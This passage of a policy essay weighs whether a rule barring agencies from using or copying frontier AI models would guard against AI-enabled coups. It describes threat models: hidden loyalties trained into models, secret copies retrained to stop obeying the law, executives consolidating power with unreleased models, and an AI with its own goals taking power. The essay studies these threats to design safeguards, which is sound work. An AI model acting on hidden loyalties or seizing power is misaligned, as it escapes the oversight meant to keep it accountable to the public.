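Critics who fear the government more than foreign spies could object that the rule is too weak. The best-known account of the danger they have in mind is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that someone who seizes power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do their work. It identifies three sources of risk: officials could build AI systems openly loyal to one leader, somebody could secretly train a loyalty into a system that others trust, or a small group could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

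A rule that let agencies defend AI systems but not use them would reduce some of these risks. The ban on altering the model would cover a visiting engineer who tried to plant a hidden loyalty in it, and the ban on copying would bar an agency from making a secret copy it could train to obey one official. But a president who intends to stay in power illegally has little reason to fear a two-year prison sentence. Rozenshtein warns that a president could veto such limits, and that the executive could interpret them narrowly, ignore them, or hide violations by classifying them.

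The argument about refusals also weakens over time, because it assumes that the government needs people who might refuse. Both Forethought and *AI-Enabled Coups* expect AI to replace many of those people. A rule that gives engineers the courage to refuse would then protect very little. Forethought suggests "law-following AI", which means training models used by the government to obey the law as well as their instructions. Rozenshtein likes the idea but says researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means. Law-following AI would also fail if an agency copied the weights and retrained the model to stop obeying the law, so it depends on the ban on copying.

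For now, though, a takeover would need quite a few people to maintain the chips, give the model access to other systems and explain its unusual activity to colleagues. The rule would probably help most in the next few years, while such people are still necessary, and against officials who want to stretch their powers without openly breaking the law. Most of the conduct in Los Angeles fits that description, since officials there reworded their requests.

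The company's own leaders may be just as dangerous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use their models internally, describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model and begins using it to consolidate power. An assist-but-not-use rule does not address this threat. It could even make such a takeover easier by restricting security agencies, which are among the few outsiders who might notice. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, but a rule that only keeps the government out would leave those capabilities with a single group.

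Either kind of takeover may also make it easy for an AI with goals of its own to take power itself. In a LessWrong reply to *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argued that people who seize power with AI would have to trust it completely, since they could not easily use other humans to control it.

A companion clause could apply the same method to the company. Nobody there, including the chief executive, could run an unreleased model without leaving a log, and the outside body that watches for misuse by the agency would also watch for misuse by executives. Changing a model's training or safeguards would require approval from several people who do not all report to the same executive. Congress should be careful about who the supervisors are. If the president could appoint them, a law meant to restrain company executives would give the president's allies a permanent place inside every frontier developer.

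Congress may not have much time to pass either clause. According to Executive Functions, people talked a great deal about the president's domestic military powers near the end of Trump's first term, yet neither Congress nor the White House showed much interest in reforming them during the Biden years. Politicians rarely want to limit a power their own side holds. An agency that does not yet depend on frontier models will probably resist such a rule less than one that has used them for years.
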